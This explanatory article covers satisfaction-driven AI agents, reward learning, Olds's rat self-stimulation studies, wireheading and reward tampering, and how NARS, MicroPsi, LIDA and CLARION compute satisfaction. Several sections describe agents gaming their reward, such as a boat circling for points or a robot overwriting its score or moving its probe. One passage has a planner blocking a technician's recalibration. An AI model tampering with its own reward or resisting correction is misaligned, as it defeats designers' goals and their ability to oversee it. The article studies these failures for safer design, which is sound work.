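# Agents driven by a measure of their own satisfaction: how they work, how they fail and how they can be made safer

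## What it means for an agent to be driven by its own satisfaction

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, such as a warehouse robot or a chess program. Designers give some agents needs, which are internal quantities, such as stored energy, that the agent should keep near a target. A program then combines the state of all those needs into one number, called a satisfaction variable, which summarises how well the agent is currently meeting its needs or goals, by the agent's own measurements. The agent uses this number to decide what to do, or to learn what to do. Several cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete artificial mind, compute a satisfaction variable.

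"Satisfaction" is only a label for this quantity. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, but these agents' behavior does not depend on whether anyone finds one. The machine acts to raise a number inside it, and there may be more than one way to do that.

### Reward, utility and the world model

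Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it accumulates more reward over time. Usually the quantity to maximise is a discounted sum,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after another counts for about a third as much.

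In textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a "critic" in the agent's environment. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that the "agent" in these diagrams is only the component that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the robot. The critic is therefore inside the robot's own body, much as an animal's reward system is inside its skull, and the reward isn't a prize that somebody hands over. Barto prefers to call the critic's output a "reward signal", because psychologists use "reward" for the food or drink itself, but machine learning researchers usually call the signal "reward".

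The standard theory assumes that the learner cannot rewrite the critic at will. In a real robot, both may run on the same computer, and the mathematics does not prevent the learner from changing the critic.

A utility function also produces numbers, but an agent uses them before it acts. The function scores outcomes so that the agent can compare plans. To predict what its actions will do, the agent needs a world model, which is an internal representation of its surroundings. One agent can have all of these. Barto notes that the simplest reinforcement learners just link situations to actions, while more complicated ones learn models and plan with them.

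### A greenhouse robot, once round the loop

A robot that looks after a greenhouse might monitor soil moisture and its own battery charge. Soil moisture is outside the robot, but the program treats its reading of it like any other need. Each quantity has a target value, called its set point. The program scores each reading by how close it is to the set point, from 0 at the far end of the scale to 1 on target, and the robot's satisfaction is the average of the two scores.

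The loop begins at the sensors. This morning the soil scores 0.4 and the battery 0.8, so satisfaction is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. An agent's drive is the total distance of its needs from their set points. The soil is 0.6 below its set point and the battery 0.2 below, so the drive is 0.8. For this robot, satisfaction is 1 minus half the drive.

The robot then chooses the action with the highest predicted satisfaction. Suppose the world model predicts that watering will lift the soil score to 0.9 and run the battery down to 0.7, for a satisfaction of 0.8. Recharging would fill the battery and leave the soil as it is, for a satisfaction of 0.7. The robot therefore waters, its sensors take new readings, and the loop starts again.

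A robot without a world model can learn the same habit, but more slowly. It tries different actions, and its learning algorithm strengthens whatever it did before a good score. Barto describes a common design in which the agent monitors variables such as power, fuel or temperature and converts any reduction in drive into a reward. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that an animal repeats an action because it relieved a bodily need.

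The average throws information away. Soil at 0.2 with a full battery also gives 0.6, although the plants are a good deal drier.

### Indicator, reward or goal

Engineers can put the same 0.6 to three quite different uses, and the dangers are not the same.

The mildest use of a satisfaction measure is as an indicator that adjusts attention and effort. When satisfaction drops below some threshold, the greenhouse robot might read its probes every minute instead of every hour and put off sweeping the floor. Temple University's *Self-monitor and Self-control*, an outline from a course on artificial general intelligence, sketches something like this for a reasoning system called NARS. It treats feeling as self-monitoring, attaches a "desire-value" to the system's own status, and lists emotion as a means of controlling both mind and body. As long as no other part of the system is learning or planning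 to raise the number, nothing pushes it upward, and an error in it causes the sort of trouble any faulty gauge can cause. The robot might tend healthy plants needlessly or idle while plants wilt.

When the number is used as a reward, it shapes what the agent learns. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes between using a reward to define the task and using it to lay down "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. The greenhouse score mixes the two. The soil half defines the task and the battery half is there to help the robot keep working, yet the training algorithm gives them equal weight. The larger danger is that learning strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high number, whether or not the plants got any water. An agent that stumbles often enough on a way to raise the score without watering the plants will learn to repeat it, even if it has no idea that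 the score exists. Whether an agent trained this way also comes to pursue the score for its own sake is disputed.

An agent whose goal is a high score can find ways to tamper with the score by planning, without first coming across them by chance. Its planner searches for actions that the world model predicts will lead to high satisfaction. If the model covers the moisture probe, the memory chip and the line of code that takes the average, the planner can consider interfering with those parts, and it ranks such plans on the same scale as plans to use a hose. It may also favour plans that stop a technician from recalibrating the probe, if recalibration would lower the score. With this kind of goal, a better world model makes the problem worse because it lets the planner find more such plans.

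A greenhouse robot can plan just as hard to keep the plants watered as to keep its score high, so planning itself isn't the problem. "The plants are watered" is a world-referring goal, because its content is a state of affairs outside the agent's own measurements. "The score is high" is a self-referential goal, because its content is a state of the agent itself. On an ordinary day the two goals lead to identical behaviour, and an observer could not tell which one the robot has. The behaviour differs when the probe's reading no longer reflects the state of the soil. If the probe ends up in a cup of water, for example, the score is excellent but the plants are dry. A robot that plans for the plants should then treat the reading as bad evidence and look for better evidence, while a robot that plans for the score has no problem to fix.

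### The rats that gave wireheading its name

The standard comparison for such a robot is a rat with a wire in its brain. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds arrived at McGill University, where a graduate student, Peter Milner, taught him to implant electrodes. They were aiming for the reticular formation, a region of the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and put his first electrode much too far forward. He let the rat roam a table top, switched on the current now and then, and noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where the current had come on. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) attributes their discovery to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight". The rat died before they had finished testing it and they could not recover its brain, so nobody ever confirmed where the electrode's tip lay. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*,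 an X-ray suggested that it was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus.

*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account of a test on a hungry rat. The experimenters gave the rat no food for 24 hours, then placed it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

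In an experiment published in 1954, Olds and Milner put rats in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. For three hours, each press of the lever sent current into the rat's brain. Then, for thirty minutes, the lever did nothing. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They considered stimulation at a site rewarding if the rat pressed more often when the lever was live, punishing if it pressed less often, and neutral if there was no difference. They found sites of all three kinds. In the septal area, the current's control over the animal was "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

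The dead lever makes the result convincing, since rats press levers for all sorts of reasons. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later measured the difference. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or fewer after that. Stimulating a rewarding site brought 200 presses an hour or more, and the most effective sites brought 5,000 to 7,000. Olds also reported evidence against a mere compulsion to press. Rats learned a maze to reach the pedal, and their first run of the day, before they had felt any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. To reach a lever, rats would also cross a grid that gave them more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear to reach food.

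Retellings have exaggerated Olds's results. Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation completely displaced the rats' interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to early death. *Dopamine and Beyond* confirms that rats will choose the stimulation over food and water, but Olds's figures show that their drive for it, though very strong, wore off at some electrode sites. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started pressing again. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, where the effect was first found, pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had the lever for 24 hours.

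An animal's reward system normally becomes active because the animal has eaten, drunk or mated. The electrode activated it without any of these, and the hungry rat in the runway was still hungry. Olds took the findings as evidence against the theory that reward is only a reduction in drive. The greenhouse robot's reward is a reduction in drive, because its designers defined it that way. But the number in its memory and the water in the soil are still separate things, so something could change one without the other, much as the electrode activated the rat's reward system without food. The comparison is limited because experimenters implanted the electrode and the rat only found the lever, whereas an agent that can alter its own software might do the equivalent of both.

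AI researchers borrowed the word "wirehead" from science fiction. In a 1969 novella by Larry Niven, investigators find a man who starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain, and Niven calls such a person a wirehead.

### Wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Reward hacking, the broadest of three terms that writers often confuse, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a program for playing a boat-racing game that learned to circle one spot, collecting points, and never reached the finishing line. The scoring code worked as written, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, a failure the paper calls specification gaming. A greenhouse robot that waters only the soil around its probe fails in the same way.

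Reward tampering is narrower. The agent changes the process that computes the reward, or the information that the process uses. Editing the moisture set point tampers with the process, and moving the probe into a cup of water tampers with the information.

Wireheading means raising one's own reward or satisfaction signal directly, instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to track. In the simplest case, a robot writes 1.0 into the memory location that holds its satisfaction. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent that earns more reward the less dirt it observes, finds the address where the reward is stored, and edits it. A software agent that wireheads is nearly always tampering, but a robot can also tamper without wireheading, as when it corrupts its own set point by accident and scores worse as a result.

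Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, especially in cases involving an agent's senses. Yampolskiy calls it "indirect wireheading" when an agent arranges false inputs for itself, whereas Majha and colleagues count any corrupted observations as wireheading. They also conjecture that an agent's goals can come to conflict with its designer's only through wireheading or specification gaming. That seems too narrow, because an agent that learned the wrong goal from a perfectly good reward would not fit easily into either category.

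The distinction matters most when someone tries to fix the agent. A better scoring rule would have made the boat finish the race, but it would not stop a robot from overwriting its score.

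## How cognitive architectures compute an overall satisfaction value

How easily an agent could overwrite its own satisfaction value depends on where the value sits in the agent's design and which other parts can read or change it. Cognitive architectures differ in this. One of the more fully described designs is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which Pei Wang and his colleagues have been developing since the 1990s.

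NARS gets its goals while it is running, some from users and some from its own reasoning, rather than starting with a short list of needs like the greenhouse robot's soil and battery. It usually has more goals than it has time for. In *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) include this shortage in their definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The program repeatedly picks a concept from memory, then a task and a belief filed under that concept, and draws whatever conclusions the two allow. The picks are random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be picked, and when memory fills up the program deletes the items with the lowest priority. In *The Emotional Mechanisms in NARS*, Wang, Talanov and Hammer (2016) argued that a system working under such shortages needs emotion. This "emotion" consists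 largely of numbers that help determine what the program works on next.

### From evidence to a satisfaction value

Every belief in NARS has a truth value made up of two numbers. The frequency, f, is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The confidence, c, depends on the amount of evidence, w, and equals w / (w + 1) at the default setting. Suppose a greenhouse robot running NARS has nine probe readings that bear on the statement "the soil is moist", and three of them support it. Then f is 1/3 and c is 0.9.

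An event also has a desire value, a similar pair that measures how strongly the system's goals call for the event. If a user enters a goal without a desire value, NARS defaults to f = 1 and c = 0.9. The satisfaction of a single event measures how close its truth value is to its desire value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A design report for the open-source version of the program has enough detail to work through an example. Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020), in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, turn each pair into one number, the expectation:

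e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

The less evidence there is, the closer the expectation e is to 0.5. In the greenhouse, the desire for moist soil has an expectation of 0.95, and the belief that the soil is moist has an expectation of 0.35. The difference is 0.6, so satisfaction with the soil is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. (The report's formula for how far a goal has been achieved is |e − e′|, which measures the difference instead of the closeness, so it seems to be missing a "1 −".) If seven out of nine readings support "the battery is charged", the same calculation gives a satisfaction of 0.8.

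The overall value is a running average. Each time NARS processes a goal, it updates the old overall value g with that goal's satisfaction m:

g′ = r × m + (1 − r) × g

The rate r is a system parameter multiplied by the goal's priority, so urgent goals move the average more. If overall satisfaction is 0.6 and the robot turns to the soil, with r at 0.2, the new value is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. When it then turns to the battery, which is less urgent and has r at 0.1, the value rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.584.

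Unlike the simple greenhouse score, this average reflects whatever the system has been working on recently. Ten more passes over the battery goal at the same rate would raise the average to about 0.72, even though neither the soil nor the battery had changed. The design partly offsets this by lowering a goal's priority each time the system processes it. The reduction is larger the more fully the system has achieved the goal, so nearly satisfied goals come up less often.

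The 2020 report has three more system-wide evaluations. Alertness measures how far the system's knowledge falls short, busyness how far its time falls short, and well-being how well its "body" is working. The target is 1 for satisfaction and well-being but about 0.5 for alertness and busyness, so a system with nothing to do scores as badly on busyness as an overloaded one. A single "pleasure value" combines all four. Wang and colleagues leave open whether it should be a weighted average or a conjunction, which in NARS means multiplying the numbers together. Suppose satisfaction is 0.6, well-being is 0.8, alertness is exactly on target, which scores 1, and busyness is far too high at 0.9, which scores 0.2. An equal-weight average gives 0.65, while the product is about 0.1 because one low score lowers a product much more than an average.

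### What the value changes, and how strongly

Overall satisfaction most directly affects priorities in NARS. The system raises the priority of concepts, tasks and beliefs that it associates with high satisfaction and lowers the priority of those it associates with low satisfaction. Wang and colleagues say this gives the system a "pleasure-seeking" tendency, and a parameter sets its strength. They describe the tendency as a "meta-task", a motivation that comes from no particular task and operates alongside all of them.

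Much like a reward, the satisfaction value strengthens whatever accompanied it when it was high, but it affects the program's actions only by affecting what the program thinks about. *Goal and Operation*, a set of lecture notes on NARS, calls the system's way of making decisions very different from reinforcement learning.

Satisfaction also shapes the system's attitude to particular things. Each concept has a "fondness" score, which moves a little towards the current pleasure value whenever NARS has worked on that concept. The score reflects only correlation, so if technicians come to the greenhouse only when something has broken, the robot's fondness for them will sink even though they make the repairs. In the 2020 report, concepts with extreme fondness scores generally get more processing, but Wang and colleagues had not settled whether negative feeling should activate a concept or suppress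 it. The choice matters for a robot in a dry greenhouse, because suppression would make it think less about dry soil.

Strong feeling lowers the confidence that NARS requires before it acts, so it can act sooner when time is short. The robot might close a valve at the first sign of a leak instead of waiting for nine readings. NARS is also more likely to create new goals when its overall satisfaction is high, and it concentrates on goals it has not yet achieved when satisfaction is low.

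Satisfaction is only one of the system's motives. Wang and colleagues write that the four evaluations serve "in a sense" as innate goals, but they reject the idea of a "supergoal" that overrides everything else, so innate goals have to compete with the rest. Their overall objective for the program is to raise the weighted sum of how far it has achieved all its tasks. They use this sum to judge ways of allocating time and memory. Although the objective sounds close to maximising satisfaction, the program doesn't hold it in memory as a goal or plan for it.

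### Letting the system reason about its satisfaction

NARS's program code uses these numbers at a level that the system's reasoning cannot access, which Wang and colleagues call "subconscious". NARS also has "feeling" operators, which turn the numbers into statements that it can reason about like any others.

In the 2020 design, the program checks each evaluation at the end of every working cycle. If the value is very high or very low, say in the top or bottom quarter of its range, the program adds an event such as feel(satisfaction) to the record of the system's internal experience, with the value as the event's frequency. An overall satisfaction of 0.58 would therefore produce no event, while a fall to 0.2 would produce one that the system could try to explain. NARS can also run the feel operator deliberately to check its current state. The system's view of itself is coarse by design. According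 to *Self-awareness and self-control*, a chapter section from Wang's online book on intelligence, its operations on its own truth, desire and priority values use relative terms such as "high" and "low" rather than numbers.

Once satisfaction is a statement, NARS can combine it with other statements. The 2018 paper gives the example of regret, which combines dissatisfaction, a past event and the system's own part in causing it. A misfortune that somebody else caused would fall under a different concept. These categories are useful because they group situations that call for similar treatment. For example, a system with a concept of danger can learn general ways to respond to dangers from very different sources.

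The same mechanism could produce a self-referential goal. NARS learns that one event tends to follow another when the two occur close together in time, and it derives new goals by working backwards through such beliefs. If high satisfaction regularly follows recharging, NARS can form a belief that links the two. Given a goal of high satisfaction, it could then derive a goal of recharging, just as it would derive a goal of opening the tap from a goal of watering the plants.

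### Why Li moved emotion out of the reasoning

A feeling may have little effect on a system that represents it only as a statement. For a 2018 study, Xiang Li, then a doctoral student of Wang's, tried to have NARS acquire emotions through learning. One statement said roughly that if the system wants something to happen and believes that it has happened, the system feels happy. *Functionalist Emotion Model in Artificial General Intelligence* (Li, 2021) explains why he dropped this approach. NARS could conclude that it was happy, but the conclusion did not redirect its attention or change its actions. In the fear example, the system did come to want to escape, but nothing connected this desire to the goal under threat, so it could not identify the threat or choose a fitting response. Removing the emotional information did not change the reasoning.

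Li could have added rules that led straight from a situation to a response, but then emotion would have been redundant, and nobody could write a rule for every situation. He decided to build the mechanism into the program and let the system learn only what sets an emotion off and how to respond to it. The appraisal begins by asking whether an event matters to any goal. If it does, the program compares desire with fact:

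| The system's desire | What is the case | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| wants the event | it has happened | positive |
| wants the event | it has not happened | negative |
| does not want the event | it has happened | negative |
| does not want the event | it has not happened | positive |

The valence is positive exactly when the two sides match. This is again event-level satisfaction, reduced to a yes or no, and it applies to any event. Adding time and expectation yields seven emotions. For instance, satisfaction concerns events that have already happened, while fear arises when the system expects the opposite of what it wants. The program responds to fear by raising the priority of the threatened goal. A signal tied to one goal also shows which goal is in trouble, unlike a low overall value.

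Li tested the design on a simple game in which NARS controls an aircraft and shoots down enemy planes. NARS began with 200 random actions and had to learn from them what worked. In one form of the test, the game then stopped reminding NARS of its goal. Over 200 seconds, NARS with emotions selected the goal for processing at least twice as often as NARS without them, and it played better. The more frequent selection was expected because hope and fear raise a goal's priority by definition. The better play is more informative, but without reminders the goal usually faded in the version without emotions, which then stopped acting on it. The test shows that emotions can keep a goal active without reminders, but it is weaker evidence that they improve reasoning in general.

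The aircraft's goal was "SELF is good", a statement about the system itself, and NARS learned to achieve it by destroying planes. Sometimes a bullet hit a plane on the left while the aircraft was moving right, and NARS counted this as evidence for flying away from its targets. The aircraft could then sit at the edge of the screen because of this mistaken belief. NARS recovered through "disappointment", in which each failed prediction counts as evidence against the belief that produced it. This works only if the "good" message stops arriving when the aircraft stops hitting planes, because otherwise the prediction doesn't fail.

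### Goals that outlive their purpose

A satisfaction value can also be misleading when every measurement is correct, because the goals it summarises may have changed. NARS seldom achieves a large goal in one step, so it derives smaller goals and then processes them independently. In *The self-organization of goals*, another part of the same online book, Wang calls the result "goal alienation". A goal that began as a means becomes an end, and pursuing it may no longer serve the original goal or may even hinder it.

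The greenhouse robot might derive the goal "the tank is full" from "the plants are watered". Suppose the pipe from the tank to the beds splits. The robot can keep filling the tank, and its overall satisfaction rises each time it processes that goal, because the running average treats derived goals the same as goals given by users. If carrying water to the tank drains the battery, the robot has less charge left for the beds. Nothing has tampered with the score, and the robot correctly believes that the tank is full.

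NARS has some protection against acting rashly on a derived goal. When it derives a new goal, it first updates the desire value of the statement the goal concerns, taking into account all the other goals that bear on that statement. It pursues the statement only if the desire value is high enough. This catches many conflicts at the start, but it does not detect when the reason for a goal later disappears.

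Wang argues that the problem is unavoidable, because a system with limited memory cannot keep track of where every goal came from. A derived goal may also be worth keeping after its parent has gone, because other goals have come to depend on it. Wang starts from the work of the psychologist Gordon Allport, who used the term "functional autonomy" for the way derived goals become independent of their parents. He admires much of what results, such as people's enjoyment of music and games for their own sake, whatever purposes these once served. But he concludes that giving a machine benign "super goals", such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, cannot guarantee good behaviour, since even goals derived from good ones can turn out badly. A system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with the originals would be safe but, Wang says, would have no intelligence.

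The argument about memory convincingly shows that a system cannot check every derived goal all the time, but it does not rule out checking some. A robot might well re-examine the few goals that take up most of its day. Wang does not expect intelligent machines to escape control altogether, but he puts more weight on their experience, because the beliefs they learn from it determine which goals they derive.

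### Needs and urges in Psi and MicroPsi

Psi theory, developed by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, describes how a mind might work in enough detail to program it. The theory starts from needs that stay the same throughout an agent's life. One of Dörner's examples is a small steam-driven vehicle that has to find fuel and water. A need resembles a leaky tank whose level falls over time or as the agent uses something up. The gap between the level and the set point produces an urge, a signal that something is lacking.

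The obvious needs are fuel, water and an undamaged body. Dörner added affiliation, which is a need for acceptance by others, and two needs that concern the agent's own mind, certainty and competence. Confirmed predictions satisfy the need for certainty, and success satisfies the need for competence. Joscha Bach developed Dörner's theory further and implemented it in an architecture called MicroPsi.

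The agent receives a pleasure signal when something relieves a need and a displeasure signal when a need suddenly grows worse. These signals teach it which situations and actions to seek out and which to avoid, so relief works as a reward. To choose its next action, the agent considers both how strong each urge is and how likely it is to be able to satisfy that urge. The motive it is already pursuing gets a small advantage, because otherwise an agent that was equally hungry and thirsty might keep switching between food and water without reaching either. Urges also affect how the agent thinks in general, for example how aroused it is and how closely it examines its surroundings.

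Psi's pleasure signal measures a change, whereas satisfaction in NARS measures a level. A greenhouse robot built on Psi would get a strong pleasure signal when watering took the soil from 0.4 to 0.9, and none if the soil stayed at 0.9 all week. A robot running NARS would record high satisfaction every time it came back to the well-watered soil. An agent that learns from changes has less reason to stay with a need it has already met. But it could get a second pleasure signal by letting the soil dry out and watering it again, unless the displeasure from the drying is at least as strong as the pleasure from the watering.

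Li considers MicroPsi's built-in needs its main difference from NARS, which in his account has none and receives every goal from outside or derives it from another goal. The 2020 report, which he co-wrote, brings NARS closer to MicroPsi by describing satisfaction and well-being as innate goals of a sort. But MicroPsi's needs are for specific things, such as fuel or company, while a NARS system with the goal of high satisfaction still has to get the substance of its goals from somewhere else.

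### Feelings in LIDA and drives in CLARION

Two other architectures divide the computation among many smaller signals. LIDA, developed by Stan Franklin and his colleagues, is based on a theory of consciousness in which pieces of information compete and the winner becomes available to the whole mind. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) bases LIDA's motivation on feelings, including emotions. Their effects range from quick alarms, through attraction and aversion, to deliberate planning. According to Li, LIDA adds up the positive and negative feelings connected with an event, and the sign of the total determines whether the event becomes more or less of an incentive. Each total applies to one event, so it can be strongly negative for a wilting plant and positive for a charger a metre away.

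In CLARION, developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, motivation comes from drives, which range from hunger to the wish to belong. Each drive seeks a moderate level of whatever it concerns, because too much can be as bad as too little. NARS similarly sets its target for busyness near 0.5. Seeking a moderate level removes the incentive to keep increasing a quantity, but an agent could still tamper with the measurement so that it shows a moderate level. Li sees a closer connection between emotion and action in CLARION than in NARS, where an emotion shifts attention and may not lead to any action.

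### Reading the value and changing it

All of these designs compare how things are with how they should be and use the result to steer attention or learning. They differ in how much of this the agent's own reasoning can access. In MicroPsi, the agent experiences a need through its urge and does not observe the need's level directly. CLARION keeps drives at its implicit level, where explicit reasoning cannot access them, and only the goals they produce appear at the explicit level. In LIDA, feelings take part in deliberation. NARS hides the exact satisfaction value but gives the agent's reasoning a rough copy through the feeling operators.

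An agent that can read its satisfaction value cannot necessarily change it. CLARION has a metacognitive subsystem that supervises the others and can set both goals and the reinforcement the agent learns from, so part of the agent controls the agent's reward. NARS has no such direct control. Wang and colleagues put its basic control mechanisms in code that the system cannot modify, and a feeling operator reports satisfaction without setting it.

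NARS can still influence what goes into the calculation through its mental operations, which are actions on its own thinking. One of them draws attention to a chosen concept. Directed at a goal that is going well, it could raise the running average in the same way as the ten passes over the battery. Another operation in the 2018 design lets the system doubt a belief by lowering the belief's confidence. In the greenhouse, the belief about the soil has a frequency of 1/3 and a confidence of 0.9, and satisfaction with the soil is 0.4. If the robot doubts the readings until confidence falls to 0.3, the expectation rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and satisfaction rises to 0.5, although the soil is as dry as before. This is a consequence of the published formulas and not an experimental result, but NARS could discover it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system may need to learn what its mental operations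 do by trying them at random, which they say brings "risks and dangers", and NARS records a report of high satisfaction in the same internal experience as the operation that came before it. By 2020 they had moved the doubt operation to their list of unresolved design issues because they had not worked out how to fit a deliberate loss of confidence into the rest of the logic.

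## How satisfaction is turned into a reward to learn from

NARS uses its satisfaction value mainly to decide what to think about. Designers who want satisfaction to train behaviour have to convert it into a reward. They can reward a high level of satisfaction or a rise in it, and the choice matters a lot. Psi theory uses the rise, which means the designer has to decide how much to reward the agent for a given reduction in a need and how much to penalise it when the need grows back. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) sets both amounts with one formula.

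Keramati and Gutkin were modelling animals, but their mathematics doesn't require a living body. Animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds, which is called homeostasis. The hypothalamus does much of this regulation, while other brain circuits learn from reward. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that the regulating system supplies the reward for the learning system.

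### Rewarding a fall in drive

Each need is one axis of a space, so the agent's condition is a point in that space and the set points together make another. The drive is the distance between the two points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first need, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the distance. The reward for a step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it.

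With n and m both at 1, the drive is the sum of the deviations, which came to 0.8 for the greenhouse robot. With n at 2 and m at 1, the formula squares each deviation before adding, so the soil's deviation of 0.6 and the battery's of 0.2 give a drive of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. If a thorough watering brings the soil up to its target and runs the battery down to 0.7, the deviations become 0 and 0.3 and the drive falls to 0.09. The robot's reward is the size of that fall, 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31.

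Squaring makes large deviations matter more. Raising the soil's moisture from 0.6 below target to 0.3 below cuts the drive by 0.27, and raising it the rest of the way cuts it by only 0.09. Adding water beyond the target gives a negative reward.

Squaring the deviations also makes an agent cautious. A need that is 0.1 off target every day adds 0.01 a day to the drive. A need that is 0.5 off every fifth day has the same average deviation but adds 0.05 a day on average. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent could stay in either of two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

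When n > m > 1, a pressing need also makes it less rewarding to satisfy a different one. With n at 4 and m at 2, bringing the soil up to target gives the robot a reward of 0.32 when its battery is 0.2 below target, but only 0.09 when the battery is 0.8 below. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger suppresses an animal's interest in sex.

### Why the total cannot exceed the starting drive

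If the soil dries out again and the battery returns to 0.8, the drive climbs back to 0.40 and the robot receives −0.31. The round trip has earned it nothing. The same cancellation occurs over any sequence of steps. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and Dₜ for the drive after the last step, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

Every drive in between appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus, so it cancels out (a telescoping sum). Since a drive is never below zero, the total can never exceed D₀, however long the agent works. For the greenhouse robot, D₀ is 0.40.

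Metoyer (2026) proves in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that the ceiling also holds with discounting and when needs grow by themselves. Metoyer's agent has three needs, each starting 0.5 from its set point, so with squared deviations it can earn at most 0.75 from satisfying them in an episode. A fixed bonus for each useful event has no such limit, because an agent that earns a bonus whenever it picks up a key can keep dropping the key and picking it up again until the episode ends. The ceiling limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting the signal, but Metoyer found that a standard learner still tried to exploit it.

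The ceiling holds only if the agent loses reward when its drive rises. Otherwise the greenhouse robot would earn 0.31 every time the soil dried out and it watered again. A Psi agent could also gain reward by repeating this cycle if the drying displeased it too little.

### What discounting does

With no discounting, the robot's total reward depends only on its drive at the start and at the end. Suppose one robot brings its drive from 0.40 to zero on the first step and keeps it there, while another leaves the plants dry for nine steps and brings its drive from 0.40 to zero on the tenth. Both earn 0.40. With γ at 0.9, the first robot still earns 0.40, but the second earns about 0.15.

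The general result comes from collecting terms in the discounted sum. D₁ appears as −D₁ in the first reward and as +γD₁ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁, and the later drives work the same way:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

For an agent that runs indefinitely, the weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the amount subtracted is a weighted average of all future drives, with the nearest ones counting most. The agent cannot change D₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping that average as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin's central result is therefore that, when an agent discounts, seeking this reward is the same objective as keeping its needs close to their set points.

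They suggest that this need for discounting explains why animals discount future rewards at all. The explanation is less convincing than it may look from the algebra, because the need for discounting comes from rewarding the agent for changes in its drive. An agent that lost reward in proportion to its drive at every step would have a reason to keep its needs stable even without discounting.

Even with discounting, a robot gains nothing by neglecting a need in order to relieve it later. If it starts on target and lets the soil dry out, the loss comes first and the later gain counts for less. But if it has to accept one good and one bad change that cancel out, it will take the good one first. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a prediction that experimenters could test on animals.

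### Acting before a need arises

Hull's drive theory could not easily explain why animals sometimes act before they need anything. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a 1980 experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

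A simulated agent with the drive-based reward learned the same response. Warming up temporarily moves the agent away from its set point, but this loses less reward than it saves when the ethanol arrives. A greenhouse robot could similarly learn to water slightly past the target before a hot afternoon.

An agent that learns from experience could die before it learns what to avoid, so Keramati and Gutkin also tested whether an agent would wander into extreme states. It started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. Random steps tend to reverse direction before they take an agent far, and each return gives it another chance to learn which direction is worse. This protection depends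 on small steps, because a robot that can empty its water tank with one command could do serious harm before it learns anything.

### When the reward comes from an estimate

Food takes time to digest, but animals learn from it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain calculates the reward from taste and smell, which it uses to estimate what the food will do for the body. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth. Animals that received the same amount directly into the stomach did not learn, although the water relieved their thirst just as well. Animals also work for saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads the brain to expect some.

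Reward and stability are equivalent only if such estimates are right on average. Suppose the greenhouse robot calculated its reward from how long the hose had been open. After the tank ran dry, it could earn 0.36 at every step for supposedly bringing the soil up to target, while the soil stayed just as dry. The ceiling of 0.40 would no longer apply, because each reward would be calculated from the soil's real state before the step and a wrongly estimated state after it.

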